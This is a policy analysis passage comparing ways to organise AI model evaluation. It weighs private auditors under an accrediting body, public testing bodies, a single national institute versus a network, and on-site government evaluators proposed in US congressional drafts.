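Some experts would leave most testing to private auditors and have a public body supervise them. Private firms can hire quickly and pay salaries that governments cannot. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust. The first matches the best current practice, the second is their recommended next goal for the leading companies, and the top two are not yet feasible. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and may benefit from such a market, but they are frank about its weaknesses, especially auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them.

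The bills in Congress show how hard it is to remove that dependence. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a company could still hire a different evaluator the following year. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer.

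Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the US, to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved where failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation they take a large part in every stage, whereas private auditors check the security of radio devices under government supervision. For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms would audit companies' management and security and test models from the outside. The study describes what governments do without measuring how well it works, so it is only moderate evidence for this division. The division still makes sense because it would use scarce public experts where a conflict of interest could do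 the most damage.

A single large national institute would avoid most of the burden of coordination. It could also protect secrets more easily and offer specialists better careers. The UK institute is the best argument for this approach. Transformer notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by its much smaller US counterpart. But if a government silences or underfunds its only institute, no other can take over the work. The US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Small countries also could not afford a large institute. A network needs at least one or two strong institutes, so extra money for them would help under either plan.

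Government evaluators could also work inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would require this, according to the December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Evaluators on site could see internal models, training records and failed safeguards that an outside institute might never hear about. But they might grow too close to the people they work with, and they would report only to their own government.

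Their work would resemble a factory inspection, while the network's would resemble laboratory testing, and each could support the other. An evaluator on site could confirm that the company had given the network the right version of a model, and the network could then test the company's claims about that version.
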